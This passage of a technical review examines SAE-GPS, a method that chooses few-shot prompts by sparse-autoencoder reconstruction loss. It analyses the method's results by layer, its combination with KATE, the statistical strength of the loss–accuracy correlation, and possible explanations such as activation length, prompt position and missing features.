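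The two earliest layers are much less useful. At layer 14, the gain over the average prompt is 0.72 points on restaurant reviews and 0.13 on laptop reviews, both within about one standard error. At layer 21, the direction reverses on restaurant reviews, where accuracy is 81.22 for the lowest loss and 80.67 for the highest. The standard errors there are more than a point each, so this is better read as a failure to find any signal than as good evidence that low loss is better. On laptop reviews at the same layer, accuracy is still 2.00 points higher for the highest loss than for the lowest.

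These results limit how much computation can be saved. Stopping at layer 14 would require only 5.7 passes but would lose nearly all of the benefit. The layers that clearly work require at least 10.3 passes.

The kind of SAE doesn't obviously explain the pattern. SAE-GPS got its best restaurant score with the layer 28 SAE, which was trained on the base model rather than the model it was applied to. But each layer has its own SAE, and these SAEs can differ in sparsity, so the table compares six SAEs as well as six layers.

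### Was the layer fixed before testing?

Cho and colleagues don't say how they chose the layer for their main results. They give layer 32 as the default, but the Gemma sentiment scores in their comparison with Llama are identical to the layer 28 scores to two decimal places, for both the highest and the lowest loss. The Gemma score on MMLU may also come from layer 28, but they don't confirm this.

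If they chose the layer after seeing the test scores, the reported gains would be somewhat too high. Choosing it on a validation set could have avoided this. They built one from the training data, with 300 labelled items per label where available, but don't say what they used it for. If they used it to choose the layer, the test scores are fair, but then the method needs labelled data after all, at least once per task or model.

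For the default of layer 32, they cite *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer five sixths of the way through models of the GPT-4 family and three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, because they expected such a layer to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. In a 42-layer model, these fractions correspond to layer 35 and roughly layer 32, whereas layer 28 is only two thirds of the way through. Gao and colleagues were also choosing where to train an SAE, not where its loss is useful for choosing prompts. They scaled every activation to the same length before computing the error.

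I don't think switching from layer 32 to layer 28 inflated the results, because layer 32 scores slightly higher averaged over the two sentiment tasks (80.99 against 80.88). Using layer 35, as the five-sixths rule suggests, would still have given gains of 1.95 and 2.52 points. I am more concerned about how someone with a new model would know to avoid layers 14 and 21. Choosing one of the six layers at random would have given an expected gain of about 1.7 points on each task, compared with 3.04 and 2.54 in the main results.

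The Llama results might not have this problem. Han's SAE exists only for layer 25, so if Cho and colleagues used it, they had no other layer to choose from.

### Starting from similar exemplars

Random exemplars are an easy baseline to beat. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced a better method, KATE, in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*. KATE uses a sentence encoder to turn the test item and each training example into vectors, then chooses the training examples nearest to the test item as exemplars. In a sentiment task on film reviews, this raised GPT-3's accuracy from 87.95% with random exemplars to 91.99%.

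Cho and colleagues adapted KATE to provide candidates for SAE-GPS. They used the language model's own embeddings to find the 30 exemplars most similar to the test item, then repeatedly drew six of the 30 at random. SAE-GPS then chose the resulting prompt with the highest loss. They report these results for Gemma:

| Task | KATE alone | KATE + majority vote | KATE + highest loss | KATE + lowest loss |
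|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 80.07 | 80.32 | 81.12 | 79.63 |
| Laptop reviews | 77.71 | 77.88 | 79.96 | 76.87 |
| MMLU | 64.33 | 64.54 | 65.65 | 64.02 |

Adding SAE-GPS to KATE raises the score by 1.05 points on restaurant reviews, 2.25 on laptop reviews and 1.32 on MMLU. The reversed control, which chooses the lowest loss, scores below KATE alone in all three cases, so here it gives the expected result on MMLU too. Cho and colleagues report no standard errors and do not say whether "KATE alone" means the six most similar exemplars or the average of the sampled sets. If it means the six most similar exemplars, part of the gain could come from sampling instead of from the loss.

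The combination beats SAE-GPS with random candidates by 1.98 points on laptop reviews and 0.45 points on MMLU, but does 2.65 points worse on restaurant reviews, where KATE alone scores below the average random prompt. Unbalanced labels may be one reason. The random prompts have two exemplars for each label, but Cho and colleagues don't mention balancing labels for KATE. Most restaurant reviews are positive, so some KATE prompts may have contained few or no negative or neutral exemplars.

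The candidates probably also differ less from one another when they all resemble the test item. On restaurant reviews, the gap between the highest-loss and lowest-loss choices shrinks from 5.49 points with random candidates to 1.49 with KATE. On laptop reviews it shrinks from 5.48 to 3.09, but on MMLU it grows from 1.09 to 1.63. KATE also makes the search require more computation, because every test item gets new candidates and the model can't reuse stored results for the exemplars.

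### Using SAE features instead of the loss

In their steering paper, Cho and Hockenmaier add a vector at the label words, which they derive from SAE features whose activity changes when a prompt repeats the test item. This steering raised scores by 3.5% on average. It doesn't use the reconstruction loss or search over prompts, but it needs labelled development data to set the vector's strength.

Hao and colleagues (September 2026) return to choosing exemplars, but they also use features instead of the loss. They try 32 sets of exemplars on each of 64 labelled queries. For classification, they score a set by how much it increases the model's preference for the correct label over the best wrong one. They then look for SAE features that tend to be more or less active with the better of two sets for the same query. To choose a prompt for a new test item, they sum the changes in these features,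 giving each a positive or negative weight.

With four exemplars per prompt and Gemma 2 2B, this raised accuracy from 73.8% with a random choice to 80.5% on restaurant reviews, and from 76.0% to 81.9% on laptop reviews. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose less, from 76.8% to 80.1% on restaurant reviews and from 79.9% to 80.1% on laptop reviews. The models, metric and number of exemplars differ from those of Cho and colleagues, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better. Hao and colleagues do not cite SAE-GPS, and none of their baselines uses reconstruction loss.

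They did, however, check whether the SAE was necessary by replacing its features with the model's raw activations in the version of their method that retrieves individual exemplars. Average accuracy over four classification tasks fell from 77.3% to 73.4%, which suggests that the SAE contributes something beyond what is easy to read from the raw activations. But that result concerns the part of an activation that the SAE captures, while SAE-GPS chooses prompts by the size of the part the SAE misses.

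## How strong is the correlation?

Across prompts, higher reconstruction loss is associated with better performance. The correlation may well be strong, but 20 prompts are too few to tell whether it is moderate or nearly perfect. Across individual test items, the correlation is probably also positive but much weaker, perhaps 0.08. Both estimates rest on assumptions because Cho and colleagues describe their correlations only in words.

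### What 20 prompts or 15 languages can establish

The usual measure of correlation is Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r computed from 20 prompts is an estimate, and another 20 prompts would give a different one. The Fisher interval shows how far off it could be. It starts by converting r to a scale on which the sampling error has about the same size whatever the true correlation is:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

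Here n is the number of points in the plot. Suppose "very strong" means r = 0.8. Then z is 1.10, and with 20 prompts the standard error is 0.243. The 95% confidence interval for z (1.96 standard errors either way) is 0.62 to 1.57, which converts to correlations of 0.55 to 0.92. Squaring these correlations shows that loss would account for between about 31% and 84% of the variation in accuracy between prompts.

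| Observed r | 95% interval with 20 prompts | 95% interval with 15 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.77 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.72 to 0.97 |

The number of test items doesn't appear in the formula, so running each prompt on more reviews would not narrow the interval.

The method works well in samples this small, at least for normally distributed data. Humphreys, Puth and colleagues (2018), in *Underestimation of Pearson’s product moment correlation statistic*, drew 1,000 samples for each of several true correlations and sample sizes. With 20 points, the interval contained the true value in 93% to 95% of samples. They also found that r tends to be slightly too low, but beyond 15 points the usual correction changes it by less than 5%, so this bias matters far less than the width of the interval.

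The between-prompt correlation is therefore probably positive if the observed r was above about 0.44, as "very strong" surely implies. However, the interval accounts only for chance in sampling the prompts, not for the choice of restaurant reviews as the one dataset to plot. If the other datasets gave weaker correlations, the published one overstates the typical strength.

The interval for languages is less trustworthy. The languages are not independent draws, since Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French are closely related and probably have similar losses and accuracies. A few unusual languages can also produce most of the correlation. If 13 languages showed no correlation but the other two lay four standard deviations below their average in both loss and accuracy, the correlation across all 15 would still be about 0.7. Recomputing r without the weakest languages would be a simple check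 for this.

### Why averaging can change the sign and the size

As in the earlier example of an easy and a hard review, the same results can give correlations with different signs. Simpler invented losses make it easy to calculate the coefficients:

| | Easy review | Hard review | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 100, right | 140, wrong | 120 | 50% |
| Prompt B | 110, right | 160, right | 135 | 100% |

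Pooling the four answers gives r = −0.30, so higher loss goes with worse performance. The only wrong answer has a loss of 140, well above both losses on the easy review. Averaging by prompt leaves only two points, and r is exactly 1 because the line through them rises.

To choose between prompts for a given review, we need the correlation within reviews, which we get by subtracting each review's averages. The losses become −5 and 5 for the easy review and −10 and 10 for the hard one, and r is 0.89. Excluding the easy review would raise r to 1, so even this coefficient depends on whether easy reviews are included.

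Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe this method for studies that measure the same people several times. In one of their invented datasets, with ten people and five measurements each, the correlation within people is 0.96, while the correlation between the people's averages is only 0.13. Here, the reviews take the place of the people, and the prompts that of the repeated measurements. The method is meant for continuous measures, so the model's probability for the correct label would suit it better than a right-or-wrong score. Similarly, Hao and colleagues compare exemplar sets only within the same query, so that differences in difficulty between queries cancel out.

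Averaging can also make a faint relationship look strong. Whether one prompt gets one review right depends mostly on details of that prompt and that review. Over 1,120 reviews these details largely cancel, while anything the prompt does to all the reviews remains. Suppose each prompt raises or lowers the loss by the same amount on every review, the within-item correlation is r for every review, and the remaining luck is independent and equally large across reviews. Averaging over N reviews then gives a between-prompt correlation of

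$$R = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/N}}$$

With N = 1,120, a within-item correlation of 0.02 becomes 0.56 between prompts, 0.05 becomes 0.86, and 0.08 becomes 0.94. Reconstruction loss can therefore correlate almost perfectly with accuracy across 20 prompts and still be a very weak predictor of whether any single answer is correct.

This only happens if the effect is shared across reviews. If each prompt raised the loss on some reviews and lowered it on others, with no overall tendency, the averages would be no more strongly correlated than the individual answers (R would equal r). The strong between-prompt correlation suggests that some prompts raise the loss fairly generally. Averaging would amplify a general effect of prompt length in the same way as a general effect of prompt quality.

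### Estimating the within-item correlation from SAE-GPS

Cho and colleagues don't report a within-item correlation, but the gains from SAE-GPS allow a rough estimate, because the method picks the highest-loss prompt separately for each test item.

If a test item is answered correctly with a share p of all possible prompts, the standard deviation of its results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Call the average of this over all test items the within-item spread, s. If loss and correctness have a correlation of r within an item, a prompt whose loss is one standard deviation above that item's average raises the chance of a right answer by about r × s. The highest of 15 losses will usually lie well over one standard deviation above the average. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected maximum of 15 draws from a standard normal distribution at 1.7359. So

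$$\text{gain} \approx 1.74 \times r \times s, \qquad r \approx \frac{\text{gain}}{1.74 \times s}$$

This requires losses that are roughly normal across prompts, a roughly linear relationship, independent candidates and a similar r for all items.

Nobody has published the spread, but 0.22 is plausible for restaurant reviews. For example, if Gemma got four fifths of the reviews right with 97% of prompts and the other fifth right with 16% of prompts, the spread would be 0.21. The average prompt would score 81% and majority voting about 80%, close to the reported scores. With a spread of 0.22, a gain of 3 percentage points implies r = 0.03/(1.74 × 0.22), or about 0.08.

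The correlation is weak. If the model gets a review right with half of all prompts, a prompt with a loss one standard deviation above average would have a 54% chance of producing the right answer. Choosing the prompt with the highest loss out of 15 would raise that chance to about 57%.

The smaller gain on MMLU, 1.26 points for Gemma, implies about 0.03 at the same spread. The estimates depend heavily on this assumption:

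| Assumed within-item spread | Implied r, restaurant reviews (gain 3.04) | Implied r, MMLU (gain 1.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

At 81% accuracy, the spread can't exceed 0.39, which it would reach only if every review had the same 81% chance of being answered correctly. The implied correlation for restaurant reviews is therefore at least 0.04. A correlation of 0.5 would require a spread of only 0.035, which would occur if, say, 7% of the reviews were answered correctly with half of the prompts and the prompt made no difference to the others. This seems unlikely, but Cho and colleagues could settle it by reporting how often each review was answered correctly, which they needed to know to identify the trivial reviews.

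With the spread still at 0.22, the gain on laptop reviews implies a correlation of 0.07 for Gemma. For Llama, the estimates are 0.06 on restaurant reviews, 0.04 on laptop reviews and 0.03 on MMLU. The lowest-loss control gives a second estimate. If the relationship is linear, choosing the lowest-loss prompt should lower accuracy as much as choosing the highest-loss prompt raises it. Using half the accuracy gap between the two choices as the gain gives 0.07 for Gemma on both sentiment tasks, but only 0.01 on MMLU, where the lowest-loss prompt did no worse than the average prompt.

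For Gemma, the same calculation gives about 0.02 at layer 14 on both sentiment tasks. At layer 21, it gives −0.01 on restaurant reviews and 0.03 on laptop reviews. From layer 28 onwards, it gives between 0.05 and 0.08.

Sampling error makes the correlation uncertain, in addition to the uncertainty about the spread. If we treat the reported standard errors for restaurant reviews as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 1.6 to 4.5 points. At a spread of 0.22, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.04 to 0.12.

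The sentiment scores also average accuracy with F1. If that F1 gives the three labels equal weight, as is common, the few hundred negative and neutral reviews affect the score more than their share of the reviews would suggest. Suppose the model first labels 140 reviews neutral and 780 positive, and gets 98 of the 196 neutral reviews and 700 of the 728 positive ones right. It then corrects 34 neutral reviews that it had labeled positive. Accuracy rises by 3.0 points, but F1 rises by about 5, so the combined score rises by about 4. If the real gains came from similar corrections, a gain of 3.04 points in the combined score would correspond to only about 2.3 points of accuracy, and the implied correlation would be 0.06.

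Cho and colleagues report results only for 15 candidates, but the formula would be easy to test with other numbers. The expected maximum is 1.16 for five draws and 2.04 for 30, so five candidates should give about two thirds of the gain from 15, and 30 should give only about 18% more than 15. For Gemma on restaurant reviews, that means gains of roughly 2.0 points with five candidates and 3.6 with 30.

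### Tasks and models that nobody has tested

All these estimates except the comparison between languages come from two language models with eight or nine billion parameters and three English test sets with very short answers.

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Sentiment towards a named target; multiple-choice science and mathematics | Topic classification, translation, summarising, programming |
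| Answers | One label or letter | Free text; long step-by-step reasoning |
| Models | Gemma 2 9B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, both from 2024 | Much smaller or larger models; newer models |
| SAEs | Gemma Scope's canonical SAEs with 131,072 features; one SAE for Llama | Other widths and sparsities; Gemma Scope 2; SAEs for Qwen |
| Exemplars | Two per label | One in total, or dozens |

Long reasoning is probably the most important gap. SAE-GPS measures the loss at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything. A one-word label follows immediately, but in a worked solution of 200 tokens, the model can still make or correct mistakes long after that point.

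Results from other ways of choosing exemplars suggest caution. Hao and colleagues tested several with Llama 3.1 8B, using one to eight exemplars. Average accuracy on four classification tasks was 70.6% with random exemplars and 77.2% with exemplars whose sentence embeddings were similar to that of the test item. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems with answers of up to 220 tokens, the embedding method did slightly worse than random choice (46.4% against 47.6%). Their own method, which uses SAE features, reached 51.4% on GSM8K, so an SAE signal can be useful for longer answers. But they read the features at layer 24 for GSM8K and at layer 12 for classification, so a layer that works for short labels may not work for reasoning.

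The direction of the correlation might also change with the task. Hao and colleagues found 497 SAE features that their method used on exactly two of the four classification datasets. For 44% of these, higher activity went with better exemplars on one dataset and worse exemplars on the other, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among the 64 features used on exactly three datasets, 61% changed direction, compared with 75% by chance. Individual features were thus only a little more consistent than chance. Reconstruction loss adds up errors over the whole activation, so its correlation with accuracy could be more stable. The correlation did have the same direction in most of the SAE-GPS experiments, but those cover only sentiment and exam questions.

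Suitable SAEs for newer models now exist. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models select an output language, uses Gemma Scope 2 and TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs could rank the same prompts differently by loss, even on the same model, because only a JumpReLU SAE can use extra features to keep its loss down on a complicated activation.

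## Why might worse reconstruction go with better answers?

Nobody has established why prompts with a higher reconstruction loss tend to give better answers. Cho and colleagues propose that a good prompt brings more knowledge into the activation, and research on what SAEs miss partly supports this. But the loss would also rise if a good prompt merely made the activation vector longer, and they don't report controlling for this.

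There are at least five possible explanations, and several could be true at once:

| Explanation | Why the loss would be higher | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Richer content | The activation contains more features than the SAE can reproduce | The normalised error rises too |
| Activation length | The vector is longer, and the SAE misses a similar share of it | The normalised error stays level or falls |
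| Position | The prompt has more tokens, so the last token comes later | Prompts with equally many tokens show no correlation |
| Committed answer | The last token carries a strong signal for one answer, which the SAE reproduces badly | The loss is highest where the model is most confident |
| Language differences | Languages differ in tokenisation, activation length and share of the SAE's training text | Only the comparison between languages is affected |

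### Richer content

In the earlier toy example, a TopK SAE kept two features of strengths 6 and 3 and missed a third of strength 2, giving a loss of 4 and a normalised error of 0.08. If a better prompt adds another feature of strength 2, perpendicular to the rest, and the SAE misses that too, the loss doubles to 8 and the normalised error rises to 8/53, or 0.15.

The Gemma SAEs have no such fixed limit, because JumpReLU lets more features be active when an activation is richer. For Gemma, richer content would therefore raise the loss only through features too weak to pass their thresholds or too rare for the SAE to have learned.

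There is good evidence that SAEs miss real features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an SAE's error a linear function of the activation (a weighted sum of its coordinates) could predict. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. The function predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the reconstruction loss (the squared length of the error) and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself.

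Engels and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates can perfectly predict its squared length if the vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength. Suppose the SAE lacks two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strengths 3 and 4. If only the first is present, the error is (3, 0) and its squared length is 9. If both are present, the error is (3, 4) and its squared length is 25. Multiplying the coordinates by 3 and 4 and adding the results also gives 9 and 25. The fit is worse when the strengths vary, but we would still expect a good fit if the error consists largely of missing features. In that case, a higher loss would mean that more features, or stronger ones, are missing, as the explanation requires.

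But missing features are only part of the error. Some of it may be dense structure that no short list of features can describe, and some comes from mistakes the SAE makes. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the reconstruction error of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The new SAE for the linearly predictable part of the error left about 54% of that part's variance unexplained, and the one for the rest left about 59%.

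The missing features also may not help with the answer. They could represent an exemplar's topic, style or punctuation. The results by layer show that a predictable error is not enough to produce a gain. Engels and colleagues got broadly similar results at Gemma Scope's layers 20 and 31, which are probably layers 21 and 32 in the SAE-GPS experiments. Yet choosing the highest-loss prompt for restaurant reviews gave no gain at layer 21 and a gain of 2.8 points at layer 32. If richer content explains the gain, the content that the SAE misses must be relevant to the task at layer 32 and mostly irrelevant at layer 21.

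Linear predictability also suggests a more modest reading of the original result. If most of the loss depends on how far the activation points in one direction, then choosing the prompt with the highest loss is roughly the same as choosing the prompt that pushes the activation furthest in that direction. That direction might correlate with correct answers for reasons unrelated to how much knowledge the activation contains.

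But a linear function may not predict the loss so well across prompts. Engels and colleagues compared tokens from all sorts of text, which probably differ far more than the same review does after different exemplars. If the differences between prompts made up a tenth of the total variance, a linear function could predict 90% of the variance and still be useless for ranking prompts. They also found that larger SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. This makes it likely that a wider SAE would rank prompts in a similar order, but for the same reason it isn't certain.

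### Longer activation vectors

Reconstruction loss is the product of two quantities:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 = \lVert x \rVert_2^2 \times \text{normalised error}$$

A prompt can therefore have a higher loss even though the SAE reproduces its activation better in relative terms:

| | Squared length | Normalised error | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 10,000 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
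| Prompt B | 12,000 | 0.18 | 2,160 |

SAE-GPS would choose prompt B, while a version that selected the prompt with the highest normalised error would choose prompt A. For small differences, the percentage change in the loss is about the percentage change in normalised error plus twice the percentage change in length. A vector that is 3% longer thus has a loss about 6% higher if the SAE misses the same share of it.

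A normalised error of around 0.2 is realistic. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If the missing part is perpendicular to the reconstruction, the normalised error is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

With a JumpReLU SAE, the two quantities can also move in opposite directions. Lengthening an activation without changing its direction generally raises the scores of the features it contains, so more of them pass their thresholds. The SAE can then reproduce a larger share of the activation, which lowers the normalised error. This could produce the pattern in the table even if prompt B contains no new content.

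The training of Gemma Scope's SAEs preserved differences in activation length. Lieberum and colleagues divided all the activations at a given site by one fixed number during training, so an activation 10% longer than another stayed 10% longer. They then rescaled the trained SAE to accept raw activations. Gao and colleagues instead scaled every activation to the same length, so a loss computed that way could not reflect activation length.

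Longer activations might go with correct answers because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Two outputs of length 10 add up to a vector of length 20 if they point the same way, but only about 14 if they are perpendicular. A prompt that leads successive layers towards the same answer might therefore produce a longer activation. If this conjecture is right, length would be a side effect of that agreement, not a cause of the correct answer. Gemma 2 normalises its activations at the start of every attention block and MLP, so doubling the vector's length would leave the normalised input nearly unchanged.

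There is some evidence that the activation's length isn't the main influence on the loss. Engels and colleagues found that length alone predicted the size of the error much less well than the whole activation did. They used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs with 131,072 features, the same width that Cho and colleagues used. The number of active features was also a poor predictor, which counts against a simple version of the richness explanation. But both tests again compared tokens from ordinary text. Among prompts for the same review, length could still account for much of the difference in loss.

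Dividing by length would show whether length matters, but the normalised measure can mislead too. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compares language models of different sizes and reports that the share of variance an SAE explains can rise because the activations themselves vary more, even while the SAE gets worse at preserving the model's behaviour. If raw loss predicted accuracy and normalised error did not, length would be the likely reason, but that would not make normalised error the better measure of knowledge.

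### Later positions and longer prompts

Reconstruction loss in the residual stream rises with a token's position before levelling off. Lieberum and colleagues measured this separately for attention and MLP outputs. For attention, the loss was nearly flat after 100 tokens. For MLPs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. They suspect that attention does more when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs mostly process nearby text.

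On that view, position partly measures content, because a later token has more context to represent. But the extra context may not be useful. A prompt with wordy examples could have a higher loss than one with short examples and teach the model no more about the task. Position could explain the link with accuracy only if longer prompts also gave better answers.

The effect is probably small for prompts of this kind. Suppose an exemplar has 30 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Six exemplars then have 180 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 24, and the longest of 15 prompts is typically about 43 tokens longer than average. At that length, the loss is rising slowly. Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each text to keep position from affecting their results. Still, the within-item correlation between loss and accuracy is probably weak too,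 so even a small effect of position could contribute to it.

The results by layer are evidence against position as the main explanation. Lieberum and colleagues found similar curves of loss by position at other layers. If longer prompts had a higher loss at every layer and also gave better answers, choosing the prompt with the highest loss should help at every layer. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, it barely helped at layer 14, and at layer 21 it did not help on restaurant reviews.

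Prompt length would also rank the candidates in the same order for every test item. If length determined the loss, SAE-GPS would nearly always choose the longest prompt and could gain no more than the best fixed prompt. SAE-GPS probably gained more, judging by the earlier, loose comparison with Cho and Hockenmaier's fixed prompts, so the loss seems to reflect more than prompt length.

### A committed answer

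The model produces its answer right after the last input token, so its activation there may contain a strong signal for one label. If the SAE reconstructs that signal poorly, more decisive activations would have higher loss. Models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so higher loss would go with better answers.

Research on task vectors bears on this explanation. In a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the task is to give the opposite word. Researchers can average the activations at the arrows over many such prompts and add the result, called a task vector, to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples. The model then tends to give the opposite of the word in that prompt.

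Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, passed task vectors through SAEs for Gemma 1 2B. At the layers where task vectors worked best, the reconstructions used more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. Adding a reconstruction to the model also helped noticeably less than adding the original vector. So an SAE can lose some of the information about which task to do.

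However, the SAE did have suitable features. Kharlapenko and colleagues started from the SAE's reconstruction and adjusted the strength of each feature to improve the model's predictions on the task while keeping the number of features low. Across several models and SAEs, this removed 50% to 80% of the active features and preserved the task vector's effect. According to *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, a forum post describing the method, it failed when the adjustment started from random strengths. The features that mattered were apparently among those the SAE had picked out, but they had the wrong strengths and were mixed with irrelevant ones.

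Some of these features were most active just before the answer. In prompts with arrows, the arrow tokens accounted for 89.8% of the features' total activation. The last token of a review prompt also comes just before the answer, so it is a reasonable place to look for information about the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B's 18 layers because task vectors worked best there, and SAE-GPS worked well at layer 28 of the larger model. Both layers are two thirds of the way through their models, but this may be a coincidence, given the different models and tasks.

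There are two reasons to interpret the poor reconstructions cautiously. First, a task vector is an average over many prompts, not an activation the model produces, and Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute part of the problem to this. Cho and colleagues measure loss on individual activations, which the SAE may reproduce better. Second, the tasks behind these vectors were much simpler than judging a review or answering an exam question.

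Easy reviews, which the model gets right with all 20 prompts, had a lower loss than the others. This is a more serious problem for the explanation, because the model is presumably confident about easy reviews, so they should have the highest loss if a strong answer signal raises it. The explanation could still be right if the simple content of easy reviews lowers the loss by more than the stronger signal raises it, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

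Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the size of SAE errors from how well the model predicted the next token. This, too, worked much worse than predicting it from the whole activation. Confidence therefore does not seem to be the main influence on reconstruction in ordinary text, although it could still have a smaller effect at the last token of a prompt.

### Differences between languages

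Comparing languages brings in factors that hardly vary, or don't vary at all, when only the exemplars change. Two of the four below would make the observed pattern harder to explain:

| Factor | Expected loss in a language the model handles badly | Matches the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens per question | Higher | No |
| Little of the language in the SAE's training text | Higher | No |
| Shorter activation vectors | Lower | Yes |
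| Less knowledge in the activation | Lower | Yes |

Tokenisers usually split text in less common languages into more pieces. The same exam question could take twice as many tokens in Yoruba as in English, so its last token would come later, where the loss tends to be higher. This effect may be small if both prompts are long enough for the loss to have levelled off, but it is the opposite of the pattern this section tries to explain.

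The SAE's mostly English training text would also lead us to expect the opposite. An SAE learns common features first, so it should have more of the features needed for English than for Swahili, and therefore a lower loss in English.

If activation vectors are shorter in Swahili than in English, the SAE could reproduce Swahili much worse, as its training text suggests, and still have a lower loss. If Swahili vectors were 20% shorter, in line with the results of Sin and colleagues, their squared length would be 64% of the English value. The share of squared length that the SAE misses (its normalised error) could then be up to 1.56 times as large in Swahili (1/0.64) before the loss exceeded the English loss. For example, a squared length of 10,000 and a normalised error of 0.20 in English would give a loss of 2,000, while a squared length of 6,400 and a normalised error of 0.30 in Swahili would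 give 1,920.

Of the two factors that match the finding, length is easier to check because it doesn't require measuring knowledge. Until someone checks it, the language plot only weakly supports the idea that knowledge raises the loss. The plot also adds little to the case for length in the comparison between prompts, because the test item stays in the same language across prompts.

### Does the model use what the SAE misses?

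The richness explanation would make little sense if SAEs missed only noise. Researchers have tested whether they do by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and measuring how much the model's predictions change.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Engels and colleagues recount that the reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more. In the residual stream, the KL divergence from the original predictions (a measure of how much the predicted probabilities changed) was roughly two to four and a half times as high for the reconstructions. The part of the activation that the SAE misses therefore affects the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size.

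This comparison may make SAE errors look unusually harmful, because the model may rarely use a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used a better baseline and found that the effect of SAE errors was no longer abnormally high. Engels and colleagues describe the new baseline as a change in the direction of the difference between two random activations. Such a change resembles the way activations naturally differ between texts. SAE errors thus seem to matter about as much as ordinary variation in the activations, which is still enough for the richness explanation.

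Engels and colleagues got a compatible result for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They split the reconstruction error into a part they could predict linearly and a part they couldn't. Adding either part back improved next-token prediction roughly in proportion to that part's size, which suggests that even the part they couldn't predict linearly matters to the model.

Even a small reconstruction error can make a model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss added by setting the activation to zero. Yet the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

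All these experiments show that a model predicts worse without the missing part, but not that it answers better when the missing part is larger. For instance, the missing part of a Swahili question could be essential for understanding the question and still contain nothing that distinguishes a good set of exemplars from a bad one.

### Comparing SAEs and comparing prompts

In most SAE research, higher reconstruction loss goes with worse performance. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes with the same number of active features and inserted their reconstructions into the language model. Squared error and the damage to the model's predictions followed a clean power law, so SAEs with higher error did more damage.

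This is compatible with the finding about prompts because the two comparisons change different things. Gao and colleagues compared different SAEs on the same text, so a higher loss meant a worse SAE. Cho and colleagues used the same SAE throughout and changed the prompt, so a higher loss came from a change in the activation. Their model also answered using the original activation instead of the reconstruction, so the SAE's errors could not affect its answers.

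Image compression works in a similar way. A program is worse than another if it compresses the same photograph into a file of equal size with a larger error. But when one program compresses two photographs, the one with the larger error may only have more detail or higher contrast. Higher contrast corresponds to a longer activation vector.

Even between SAEs, the size of the reconstruction error does not fully determine its effect on the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues let a TopK SAE use more features than it had in training. Beyond a certain number of features, its squared error became substantially worse, but the effect on the model's predictions was smaller.

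Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied a different possible consequence of poor reconstruction. They asked whether the separate effects of SAE features add up to their joint effect. In their main experiments, they removed different subsets of each prompt's 16 most active features from the activation and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They fitted an additive model, which assigns one effect to each feature, to 256 of these subsets and tested it on 128 others.

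Two of their measures describe the additive model's mistakes. The sign error is the share of subsets for which it gets the direction of the change wrong. Selection regret is how far the subset that it ranks highest falls short of the best one, as a share of the range of results. Ma and colleagues calculated rank correlations between these mistakes and the FVU for each prompt, using six SAEs at the same site in Gemma 3 1B:

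| Behaviour | FVU and sign error | FVU and selection regret |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | −0.080 | 0.011 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.114 | 0.005 |
| Identifying the indirect object | −0.013 | 0.028 |

Higher FVU, meaning worse reconstruction, went with slightly fewer sign errors, but even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 1.3% of the variation in ranks. A measure of how strongly the features interact was more closely correlated with sign error, at 0.27 to 0.43. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to whether feature effects add together.

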